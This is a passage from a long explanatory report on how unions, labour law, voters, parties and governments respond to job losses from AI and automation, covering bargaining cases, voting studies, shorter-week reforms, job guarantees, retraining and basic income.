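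The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether employers must bargain over comparable decisions. In Fibreboard (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work for less. The Court held that the manufacturer should have bargained first, because it was only trying to cut labour costs and its business stayed the same. In First National Maintenance (1981), a company ended part of its operations, and the Court held that it did not have to bargain over a decision about the direction of its business.

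Replacing workers with AI resembles subcontracting when the software does the same work for less money. A hospital that uses AI to handle discharge plans with fewer nurses would resemble the manufacturer in Fibreboard. A company that uses AI to make a product nobody could make before has a better claim to the 1981 exception. Many employers will want both to save money and to make something new, and a union rarely sees the internal documents that would show which motive mattered.

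By early 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on collective bargaining, had not decided a case on layoffs caused by AI. In May 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint arguing that Llama Productions should have bargained before using an AI-generated voice for Darth Vader in the game Fortnite. Other unions have withdrawn cases on new legal questions because they feared that President Trump's appointees to the board would set a precedent against them.

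Even a union that won such a case would mainly gain time, because the law requires an employer to bargain but not to agree. After a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually go ahead with its plan. Unions therefore try to write limits on AI into the contract, where an arbitrator can enforce them. Employers ask for a management-rights clause, in which the union gives up its right to bargain over certain decisions. The board has changed its position several times on how specific such a clause must be.

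### Consultation in Europe

Some European laws give workers a say before an employer introduces AI, even if their union has not negotiated over it. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform, which includes a lot of office software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, employers have also had to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

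Works councils have the most power over monitoring, but the law has gaps. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not monitor what they did there. When a larger employer plans mass layoffs, the works council can force it to pay compensation but cannot forbid the layoffs.

In Sweden, a 1976 law requires employers that have a collective agreement to negotiate with the union before they make an important change to the business, but the employer can go ahead if the talks fail. A 2021 Spanish law, best known for classifying food-delivery riders as employees, also requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or decides who gets or keeps a job. The law doesn't give the representatives a right to change the algorithm.

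British unions and their allies want similar rights. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, proposes that employers should have to disclose their use of AI and "consult (or even negotiate)" before introducing it, and that workers should sit on company boards. The difference between consulting and negotiating matters because an employer that only has to consult can listen to every objection and still do what it had planned. British employers must already consult before they make 20 or more people redundant, and this rarely saves the jobs.

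Employers often object that such duties are red tape that would slow AI adoption. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, answers that the Nordic countries have some of the world's highest rates of AI use. In the TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), a Swedish trade unionist says, "We don't fear new technology, we fear old technology." Workers there expect to share the gains and get support if they lose their jobs.

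The comparison is evidence against the claim that consultation prevents adoption, as is Burdin's finding that European workplaces with employee representatives used more robots. But the comparison does not prove that consultation speeds up adoption, since the Nordic countries are also rich and digitised early.

The TUC also argues that employers need their workers' cooperation now, because managers don't know enough about the work to introduce AI well. Ford, for example, rehired experienced engineers after its AI systems failed. If this is right, workers can bargain with their cooperation, as the New York printers did, but perhaps not for long. Once the engineers have helped fix the systems, the company needs them less, so the best time to ask for lasting guarantees is before they help.

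### Have employers kept to the terms?

In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by introducing AI tools without the required notice and human oversight. The ruling shows that a union can enforce an AI clause, at least where the contract sets a specific requirement such as 60 days' notice. It is much harder to prove that an employer did not try hard enough to avoid staff cuts.

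In Hollywood, August said in 2026 that the writers' protections "have held up" and that the studios were not trying to replace writers with AI. The clauses may be working, or AI scripts may not yet have been good enough to be worth fighting over, in which case the clauses have not been tested. Some of the actors' terms also seem untested, since the studios themselves said that synthetic actors were still hypothetical. Both contracts run until 2030, and AI could improve a great deal by then.

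The Hollywood unions negotiated before the studios could do without them, and they had members whom audiences know by name. Few office workers have either advantage. The clauses also restrict employers less than they may appear to. A studio that has no plans to use synthetic actors gives up little by promising to justify using them. The dockworkers' ban on clerical AI does prevent an obvious saving, but it was won by a union that had just closed every major port from Maine to Texas.

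Only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union. Law, finance and office administration are among the fields most exposed to AI and also among the least unionised. Researchers at the Brookings Institution call this the "Great Mismatch", the Roosevelt Institute notes. Non-union workers in these fields must either form a union to bargain over AI or persuade lawmakers to act. In 2025 legislators in more than 40 US states introduced over 350 bills on AI at work.

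## How do voters and parties respond when automation threatens jobs?

Workers without a union can still vote, and their votes count the same whether or not employers need their labor. Automation already seems to have helped politicians in western Europe and the United States who campaigned against trade and immigration, although workers in jobs that machines can do also tend to want more redistribution.

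### Robots and votes for the right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used each person's skills, demographic characteristics and region to estimate how exposed that person would have been to automation, given the jobs that existed there before robots spread, and combined this estimate with how fast the country was installing robots. Comparing people by their current jobs would have been misleading, because someone who had lost a factory job to a robot might already be driving a van.

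A person at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than a person at the 25th percentile, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers work. That gap is large relative to average support for these parties in the sample, which was about 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link between automation exposure and radical-right voting remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, worries about status and exposure to globalisation.

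The estimate compares people who are more and less exposed to robots, so it does not show how much of the radical right's total support is due to robots. That support has since grown far beyond 5%. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* lists election results of 28.85% for Austria's Freedom Party in 2024 and 20.8% for Alternative for Germany in 2025.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, looked for a similar effect in the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated how many robots per thousand workers each local labour market had gained between 2011 and 2015, based on its mix of industries and the robots each industry had added nationally. They compared these estimates with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012 in 3,108 counties.

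The swing to Donald Trump was 1.3 percentage points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation than in one at the 25th. The average county swung toward him by 5.9 points. But the more exposed counties also had less educated residents and higher unemployment, which could have affected the vote. When Frey and colleagues adjusted for such differences and compared only counties in the same state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points.

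A local shock, such as a struggling car plant, could still have affected both robot purchases and votes. Another estimate, meant to reduce this problem, used each area's mix of industries in 1980 and found a gap of about 0.9 points. A version based on robot use in ten European countries was too imprecise to be informative once it included all the controls.

Frey and colleagues used the 0.9-point estimate to calculate what would have happened if exposure to robots had hardly grown before the election. In that scenario, Hillary Clinton wins the presidency by carrying Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, all three of which she needed. The last column below scales their results down to the 0.4-point estimate.

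| State | Trump's actual lead | Lead with 95% less growth in robots, 0.9-point estimate | Same, 0.4-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22% | −3.75% | −1.43% |
| Wisconsin | 0.76% | −0.26% | 0.34% |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72% | −0.01% | 0.42% |

With the smaller estimate, only Michigan's result changes and Trump still wins. The calculation assumes nothing else would have been different. Without robots, some factories might have lost orders to foreign competitors, which could also have won votes for Trump. So the evidence that robots helped Trump is fairly good, but the claim that they decided the election is weak. County results cannot show whether the people who changed their votes had lost jobs themselves or were neighbours of those who had.

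### Do threatened workers want more redistribution?

Economists often assume that people with above-average incomes oppose redistribution because they would pay in more than they got back. Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, argued that people also want it as insurance against losing their income. They expected support for redistribution to depend on income and on how routine a person's job is:

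support = *a* − *b* × income + *c* × routine + *d* × income × routine

When a job is one unit more routine, support for insurance rises by *c* + *d* × income. If *c* is positive, people in routine jobs want more insurance. If *d* is also positive, the effect is stronger for higher earners, who have more to lose. A well-paid bookkeeper, for example, does routine work that took years to learn and might never earn as much again after losing the job.

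Thewissen and Rueda used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. They found, as predicted, that people in routine jobs wanted more redistribution and that this link was stronger among those with higher incomes. Other studies have not always found that workers at risk from automation want more redistribution.

These findings are compatible with the voting studies. A machine operator can want higher unemployment benefits and still vote for a party that promises to cut immigration, if immigration matters more to them or if no party they trust offers both.

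Surveys of this kind compare people in different jobs, who may also differ in other ways. Experiments avoid that problem by giving information about automation to a random group. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Learning about workplace automation did not reduce people's opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Even participants who saw evidence that automation was by far the bigger threat to jobs kept their views on immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

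An average effect of zero on policy preferences can hide changes in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans, most of whom saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, though only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Reading what researchers expect automation to do to jobs made people less worried, but it moved their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs.

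Using generative AI may affect people differently from reading about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom were given generative AI to use. Those who used it did not feel more at risk and came to like the technology more, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. So AI may increase people's support for redistribution even when they don't fear for their own jobs.

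Zhang's results suggest that campaigners will win few people over to new policies just by telling them that machines, not foreigners, threaten their jobs. The results don't refute Thewissen and Rueda, because a few minutes in a survey can't reproduce the experience of working for years in a declining occupation.

### Why anger turns to trade and immigration

Some workers may blame the wrong cause. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes to globalisation, argues that people who are losing out economically have real grievances but often misjudge their causes, and then demand policies that do little for them. The mistake is easy to make, because a factory closed by imports makes the news, whereas one that automates may stay open and just stop replacing the people who retire.

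But many workers do recognise that machines have replaced jobs. In a 2014 poll that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54 said technology replacing jobs was a reason they were out of work. Slightly fewer, 32%, named jobs going overseas.

Politicians also have a reason to talk about imports rather than automation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists agree on limiting imports but disagree on limiting automation, so a populist who attacks offshoring loses fewer supporters than one who attacks automation. A tariff also appears to make foreigners pay, while a limit on automation would restrict companies at home. Americans as a whole were divided on automation too. In a 2017 Pew survey, 58% supported limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, while 41% said businesses would be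 justified in replacing people.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites research in which generous welfare benefits did not stop workers exposed to automation from moving towards populist parties. One explanation is that benefits replace income but not the standing that came with a skilled job. A party that promises to bring the old jobs back, or to put people like them first, may then appeal more to these workers than one that offers larger benefits.

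In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says the team suspects that union decline is also part of the reason the reaction to automation took a right-wing form. A strong union could have told its members to blame the employer and demand a share of the savings. The team was still collecting data to test this idea. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues found that robots reduced union membership only slightly, so robots can explain only a little of the union decline.

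AI may change who gets blamed for job losses. Office workers can try the software that might replace them, and employers now cite AI when they announce layoffs, so blaming immigrants should be harder. But if the backlash comes mainly from losing social status, knowing why the jobs disappeared will not reduce it much, and accountants who lose their profession may react much as machinists did.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

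Politicians have begun to take positions on AI and jobs before AI has displaced many workers. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used multilingual keyword lists to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. They then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that linked AI to work, and to record whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker proposed. The model agreed with the main human coder on whether a speech was about AI and work in 98% of 538 test cases.

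Chueri and Törnberg sorted the proposals into four kinds.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | workplace safeguards, a say for workers, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

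The share of speeches about AI and work tripled from about 0.2% in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. Debate is therefore outpacing job losses, but it is mostly about adopting AI faster and much less about helping people who lose their jobs. Compensation came up only 125 times in 33 countries over more than three years.

The categories make compensation look slightly rarer than it is. A robot tax counts as regulation even if the speaker wants to spend the money on displaced workers, and a call for higher unemployment benefits counts only if the speech mentions AI or automation. However, much of the regulation has little to do with job losses. The largest topic, at 36%, was copyright and the protection of media and creative work. Safeguards against displacement made up 27% of the regulation, or about 6% of all the responses politicians proposed.

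Parties differed much more in how they described AI and work than in how often they discussed it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view presented AI as a threat to work, and regulation was the most common response. Green parties also tended to see AI as a threat but were evenly split between regulation and enablement. Social democrats, the traditional allies of the unions, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but favoured enablement overall. Liberal, conservative and Christian-democratic parties described AI as an opportunity in more than 80% of their speeches that took a clear view.

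Radical right parties gained votes from workers exposed to robots but have not taken up those workers' fears about AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it more natural to talk about national strength and falling behind other countries than about regulating workplaces. The parties could change course if many of their voters lost their jobs to AI.

Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties of the same type, perhaps because they are responsible for economic growth. Speeches are an imperfect guide to policy, because a party can praise AI in parliament while funding retraining, or warn about job losses without acting to address them.

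### What voters fear and what they value in work

Voters are more pessimistic than their representatives about AI's effect on jobs. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not yet divided voters sharply. Most knew little about AI and automation, but pessimism about jobs was widespread and many wanted the government to act. Jacobs reports that net opinion in Britain of AI's effect on jobs is minus 36, and that only 14% expect ordinary people to benefit from AI's economic effects. Danes, who get generous support if they lose a job, were on balance optimistic about AI and the economy.

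Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026 and asked what they valued in their work. A third of those whose answers showed a clear priority cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society. Another 26% cared most about pay and benefits, 23% about the company of other people, and 17% about status. These proportions hardly varied by income or between office and manual workers.

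To put a price on these values, suppose a person earns *M*, and everything else the job gives them is worth *V* more than what they could do with their time without it. The guaranteed income that would persuade them to quit is then:

*T* = *M* + *V*

Jacobs offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. Just over half would quit for 80% and about three-quarters for 100%, but a fifth refused even 120%. Among people who cared most about purpose, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who cared most about pay.

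For most workers, *V* was zero or negative, and they would accept a lower income to stop working. This weakens the argument that money cannot make up for a lost job, at least for the majority. But people who quit, unlike those who are replaced, choose when to leave and can look for something else. Of those who cared most about status, 55% said they would go on to other paid work or start a business, but few of them could do so if automation displaced workers across the economy.

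In the same survey, about 40% of white-collar workers thought AI would probably replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. But people who expected this were not significantly more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. Many did not seem to regard replacement as a disaster. Among those who cared most about purpose and expected AI to replace them, 44% still thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry.

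In one survey, people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics, especially if they valued work for more than the pay. This fits the idea that losing status matters, but the survey cannot show which belief came first. The Indian sample was mostly urban and highly educated. Google DeepMind, an AI company where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

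### Could office workers win more than factory workers did?

The people who most expect AI to replace them have political advantages that displaced factory workers lacked. Graduates and office workers vote more and earn more, and many work in law, the media or government, where they can influence public debate. Thewissen and Rueda's results suggest that a threat to well-paid routine jobs increases demand for redistribution more than a threat to badly paid ones. If AI makes professional work as easy to automate as routine work was, some high earners who now oppose a larger welfare state might come to support one.

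Parties also have reason to respond to job losses among managers and accountants. Social democrats increasingly rely on middle-class voters, and conservatives and liberals could lose some of their own supporters if they ignored these losses.

But high earners oppose redistribution until they feel at risk themselves, and many will do well out of AI. A senior lawyer who handles twice as many clients with AI shares few interests with the assistant the firm no longer hires. If employers cut jobs mainly by not hiring beginners, the losses will fall on young people, who vote less than older people. Few of these workers have a union to organize them.

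The political effect of automation may depend as much on where the affected workers live as on how many there are. Robots could influence the 2016 election because many factory workers lived in closely contested states, such as Michigan, which Trump won by only 10,704 votes. Many American office workers live in New York, California and other states that one party wins easily. Their votes have less effect on who becomes president, although they can still decide party primaries and state elections.

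A larger coalition would have to include manual workers as well as office workers. In the United States, a deep political divide makes this difficult. Trump won white voters without a degree by a wider margin in 2016 than any candidate since 1980. Office workers may also want protection for their own professions, and a former machinist has no obvious reason to support protecting accountants' jobs when nobody offered to protect machinists' jobs. The two groups might agree more easily on benefits that cover everyone.

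The US elections of November 2026 came too early to show whether such a coalition is forming. Unemployment was still low, so most voters who feared AI had jobs. Researchers could repeat the method of Frey and colleagues by comparing the vote swing in places with many office jobs exposed to AI to the swing elsewhere, but this would mostly measure the effect of voters' fear of AI.

If demand for help grows, governments may turn to training first, because parties of every kind already propose it at similar rates. Training also suits people who want to keep working, and it costs taxpayers less than a permanent income for those who cannot. That makes it easier to agree on, but training helps only if there are jobs to train for.

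## Can shorter hours, public jobs or retraining keep people in work?

Governments can try to keep people in paid work by shortening the working week so that more people share the work, hiring the unemployed, or helping them move to new jobs. Nearly all the evidence on these policies comes from recessions, factory closures and other events in which only some workers lost their jobs.

### The arithmetic of a shorter week

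Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. If each worked 32 hours, the same 4,000 hours would take 125 people, which is 25% more. But the employer may not want 4,000 hours any longer. When the week drops from 40 hours to 32, the number of workers the employer needs is multiplied by:

1.25 × *q* / *p*

Here *q* is output after the change divided by output before, and *p* is the same ratio for output per hour.

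| Output per hour | Total output | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | +25% |
| +10% | unchanged | +14% |
| +10% | −10% | +2% |
| +25% | unchanged | no change |

If an employer with 100 workers cuts hours and weekly pay by a fifth, it can hire 25 more people for the same wage bill, but the original 100 each lose a fifth of their pay. If it cuts hours but keeps weekly pay the same, each hour of work costs 25% more. The employer then breaks even only if workers also produce 25% more per hour, and at that rate the original 100 can do all the work without new hires. A shorter week at full pay can therefore create jobs only if customers, shareholders or taxpayers cover the extra cost.

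New workers also bring costs that do not depend on their hours, such as training and, in the United States, health insurance. If staff already work overtime, a shorter standard week can discourage hiring. Suppose a factory's staff work 44 hours a week. Cutting the standard week from 40 hours to 32 raises each worker's overtime from four hours to twelve. An extra worker on that schedule now costs more, while an extra hour from the existing staff costs the same as before, so the factory may lengthen hours instead of hiring.

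Not every hour cut from one worker's week becomes an hour for someone else, and economists often dismiss work-sharing as a case of the lump-of-labour fallacy. But an employer that faces little competition for workers may demand longer hours than they would choose, and a legal limit on hours could then raise employment, at least for a time.

### From the thirty-hour bill to the 35-hour week

In April 1933 the US Senate passed a thirty-hour bill by 53 votes to 30. It would have banned interstate trade in goods from any workplace where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. Its sponsor, Senator Hugo Black, hoped it would create 6 million jobs, according to Sagert's *Thirty-Hour Week*. Frances Perkins, who became labour secretary that year, recalled in an oral history held by Columbia University Libraries (2006) that the bill had looked like one of many attempts to apply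 the theories of the Technocrats, a movement that believed machines had made the old economy unworkable.

The encyclopedia article *Black Thirty-Hour Bill* reports that critics said work-sharing would spread misery instead of relieving it. The criticism had merit, because the bill did not set wages and many families could not have lived on thirty hours' pay. President Roosevelt had private doubts, and the bill stayed in House committees for five years. But the Senate vote pushed his administration to draft a broader recovery bill.

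France tried a much smaller cut in February 1982, from 40 hours to 39. The government required employers to keep minimum-wage workers' monthly pay the same and recommended this for everyone else. Over 90% of workers kept their full pay. *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2000) compared people who had worked exactly 40 hours in 1981 with similar people who had already worked 36 to 39. The 40-hour workers were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later, and those on the minimum wage fared worst. An hour of minimum-wage work cost employers about 7.5% more than a year before, because the shorter week came on top of a 5% rise in the minimum wage in 1981.

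These losses were for individuals and do not show how far total employment fell. Employers had a reason to replace existing workers, because they could pay new minimum-wage staff for 39 hours instead of 40. The study is still evidence that even a small cut in hours at full pay can harm workers.

In 1998 France began a larger reduction, from 39 hours to 35, and its economists tried to avoid this problem. Askenazy (2013) explains in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* that the cut would raise the hourly cost of labor by 11.4% if weekly pay stayed the same. The economists expected higher productivity to absorb about a third of that increase, payroll-tax cuts to offset another three percentage points, and wage restraint to cover most of the rest. Unions and employers negotiated the details, and employers used the talks to win schedules that varied with demand.

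Average hours in the private sector fell by only 5–6%, about half as much as planned, partly because many small firms never switched. Askenazy reports one estimate that the reform created 300,000 to 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002, but the payroll-tax cuts might have created many of them without any change in hours. If the scheme had covered everyone, the subsidies would have cost about €30,000 a year for each job, before counting the taxes the new workers paid.

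Estevão and Sá (2008) studied France's move to a 35-hour week by comparing employees of large firms, which had to switch first, with those of small firms. They found no effect on total employment but more turnover, as firms shed workers who had become more expensive. Askenazy objects that some small firms had already switched and some large ones had not, which blurs the comparison. Another study compared Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. Firms there counted two extra local holidays towards the reduction and so cut hours less. Employment changed by about as much in both places, but a two-day difference may be too small to have a detectable effect.

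Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, studied working-time reforms in France, Italy, Portugal, Belgium and Slovenia between 1995 and 2007. In industries where more people worked above the new limit, hours per worker fell by about 1.3% relative to other industries in the same country. If employers had hired people to cover all of those hours, employment would have risen by about 1.3%. The estimate was a fall of about 2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero but does rule out a rise that large. The method would miss any gain that reached all of a country's industries equally.

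### Sharing work in a slump

Germany has had more success with short-time work, which is temporary. An employer that runs short of orders cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay workers lose, or 67% for parents. About 1.4 million people were on the scheme in May 2009. German output fell by about 5% that year, yet unemployment hardly rose.

Short-time work was only part of the reason German employers kept people on in the recession. They also used up overtime that staff had banked in good years, and many were reluctant to lose skilled people they had struggled to find. The economists Tito Boeri and Herbert Bruecker found that short-time work schemes saved jobs in the recession, but fewer than the hours they paid for would suggest, because some employers would have kept their staff anyway.

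The scheme suits a slump because the employer expects to need its workers again. If AI has taken over their tasks for good, the state would be paying to delay a layoff. Permanent cuts in working hours did less for employment in Germany. Jennifer Hunt found that when unions there won shorter weeks in the 1980s, hourly pay rose enough to offset the lost hours, and unemployment did not fall.

### The 32-hour proposals

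In 2024 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*. It would lower the point at which overtime pay begins from 40 hours a week to 38, then by two more hours each year until it reached 32, and it would forbid employers from cutting pay because of the shorter hours. Critics told Fortune (2024) that many firms would have to hire more people or lose productivity, although supporters of work-sharing want the extra hiring.

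The bill does not limit how long anyone may work, and Rep. Takano's office (2024), which backed the House version, expected it to affect mostly hourly workers. Many of the office workers most exposed to AI are salaried and get no overtime pay, so the bill would do little for them. Sanders's staff proposed the same 32-hour week as a response to AI in the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), but justified it mainly as a way to reduce stress and improve people's lives, which a shorter week could do without creating any jobs.

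OpenAI also supports trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, though it describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The trials would "hold output and service levels constant", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. That rules out most new hiring but could prevent layoffs. Suppose AI lets 100 people do 40 hours' work in 32. The employer can keep all of them for 32 hours or keep 80 of them for 40. If each earns $1,000 a week, keeping everyone costs $20,000 a week more than laying off 20, so the employer would need an incentive or pressure from a union. A rival that chose layoffs could also charge less.

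Under partial displacement, work-sharing of this kind works best when AI takes over part of everyone's job, and badly when AI eliminates one occupation and leaves another short of workers. A shorter week for nurses would not give translators work, and it would make the shortage of nurses worse. In 1936, France's new 40-hour week left its mines short of skilled engineers. Under general displacement, there would be little work worth sharing, because the remaining hours might not pay enough to live on.

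A shorter week that prevented layoffs would also help workers bargain. The twenty people who kept their jobs would still pay union dues, could still strike, and would not compete with their former colleagues for work elsewhere.

### A guaranteed job

Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who cannot find a job. The guarantee does not depend on private employers wanting these workers, so it could in principle continue even if AI displaced workers across the economy, as long as somebody paid for it.

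The best evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian municipality that includes the former factory village of Marienthal. After the factory closed in the Great Depression, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied how unemployment affected residents. Their study and others from the period generally found that people who lost their jobs became apathetic rather than politically radical. Mass unemployment may therefore produce less protest than its size would suggest.

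*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a job guarantee that ran in Marienthal from October 2020 to March 2024 and was open to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. The researchers matched the first 62 participants in pairs and drew lots to decide who in each pair started first. The others started four months later, so the researchers could compare the two groups fairly until then.

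Participants did about eight weeks of training. They then took a subsidised job with a private employer or joined a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, carpentry and renovation. They could refuse the job without losing benefits, but nobody refused. The jobs paid the minimum in the relevant collective agreement, about €1,500 a month for full-time work.

By February 2021 the early group's average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. The early group also scored higher on an index of what work provides besides pay, such as activity, social contact and recognition. Their physical health did not clearly change. Over the whole trial, participants spent far more time in work than similar people in nearby towns.

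| Average days over three and a half years | Participants | Similar people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised work | 556 | 38 |
| Unsubsidised work | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employment | 17 | 8 |
| All work | 771 | 216 |

Most of the extra work existed only because the state paid for it. The programme raised public spending per person by only 28%, from €850 to €1,092 a month, because much of the money would otherwise have gone on benefits.

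Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points more than in a weighted average of similar towns. This gap was larger than in any of 25 places without a programme that were tested in the same way. Total unemployment fell by about one point more than the average, but roughly three in ten of those 25 places showed a gap as large. The trial nearly ended long-term unemployment among those it covered, but the extra fall in total unemployment could be due to chance. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced ordinary ones, or that people stopped looking for work while they waited to qualify.

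A national programme during mass unemployment would be very different from the one in Gramatneusiedl, which had to find useful work for about a hundred people, many with health problems or little schooling, while ordinary employers nearby were still hiring. If AI displaced ten million Americans and a programme employed them all at $40,000 each a year, including overheads, it would cost $400 billion a year before savings on benefits. Former accountants might also find a minimum-wage job humiliating.

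A US House bill from August 2026 would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, childcare and elder care without guaranteeing everyone one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that the money would come from a tax on AI companies. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so funding would grow when more people needed it. But the rate might not rise enough if many people stopped looking for work, because the official unemployment count would exclude them. OpenAI has also suggested moving displaced workers into care, education and community services, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*.

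Kasy and Lehner (2023), in a presentation of the Austrian trial, listed a better bargaining position for the worst-off as a possible advantage of job guarantees. A guaranteed job gives workers a better fallback when they negotiate pay. The translator whose pay elsewhere had dropped to $20 got $30 from an agency that could earn $60 with software alone. A guaranteed job at $26 would raise that wage to $33. If the guaranteed job paid more than $40, both would be better off if the agency used only the software and the translator took the public job.

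If private employers needed no workers, people in public jobs would bargain with the state. A strike by carers would disrupt the lives of families who depended on them, but hardly anyone would be inconvenienced if people whose jobs were created just to employ them stopped working. AI and robots might also learn to do the useful public jobs, and the government could then keep people in those jobs only by continuing to choose them over cheaper machines.

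### Retraining and wage insurance

Of the three policies, retraining depends most on private employers hiring. The largest American test is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and longer unemployment benefits for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers replaced by machines did not qualify unless trade was also a cause. The programme stopped taking new applicants in July 2022.

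An official evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants earned about $3,300 less than similar unemployed people in the fourth year after losing their jobs. The participants had spent part of that time in training, and they may have had worse prospects to begin with.

Benjamin Hyman dealt with the second problem by using differences in how often government investigators approved applications. Whether workers got help depended partly on which investigator they happened to get, which was unrelated to their own prospects. Hyman estimated that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by then. Retraining can pay off well in partial displacement, but if AI makes new skills obsolete within a few years, workers may not have time to earn back what they gave up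 to train.

Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. The trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over who earned less than $50,000 in the new job. It paid half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 to $33,000 would lose $24,000 over two years and get $10,000 back. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner. They estimated that the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the programme's cost.

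Training gives workers better alternatives to a poor offer if employers want the new skill, though a large programme could bring too many people into one occupation and lower its pay. Wage insurance makes a poor offer easier to accept and gives workers less reason to hold out for a better one, because each extra dollar of pay reduces the insurance payment by 50 cents. Neither policy would help much if displacement were general, because there would be few jobs to train for and hardly any new wages to top up.

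Two members of the House, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, have proposed a tax credit for 30% of what companies spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. It would help people whose employers already want to keep them, but people who have been laid off would get nothing unless a new employer trained them. Some of the money would also pay for courses that companies would have run anyway.

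### Counting the layoffs

Governments cannot aim help at workers displaced by AI unless they know who those workers are. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, as well as official forecasts of how automation will affect occupations. It would also commission a study of rapid retraining. A separate bill would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

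Such reports would be more complete than the announcements that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts, but they would still rely on employers to say why they cut a job. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and for months no employer answered yes. An employer may be unsure whether automation was the reason, or may fear bad publicity. Like Challenger's count, the reports would also miss jobs that employers leave unfilled. Asking employers how many people they employ and hire in each occupation would avoid the question of motive and show unions which jobs were disappearing before the next contract talks.

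## Would a basic income replace lost wages, and would it give workers more power?

Retraining and wage insurance help only people whom an employer wants to hire. A universal basic income (UBI) would also reach everyone else, because it is a regular cash payment to all, with no means test and no duty to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that governments have tried versions of UBI but none has adopted it permanently.

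Most existing benefits are narrower than a UBI. A means-tested benefit goes only to people with low incomes and shrinks as they earn more. A payment only for displaced workers would be cheaper than a UBI, but officials would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, and a graduate who had never been hired would get nothing.

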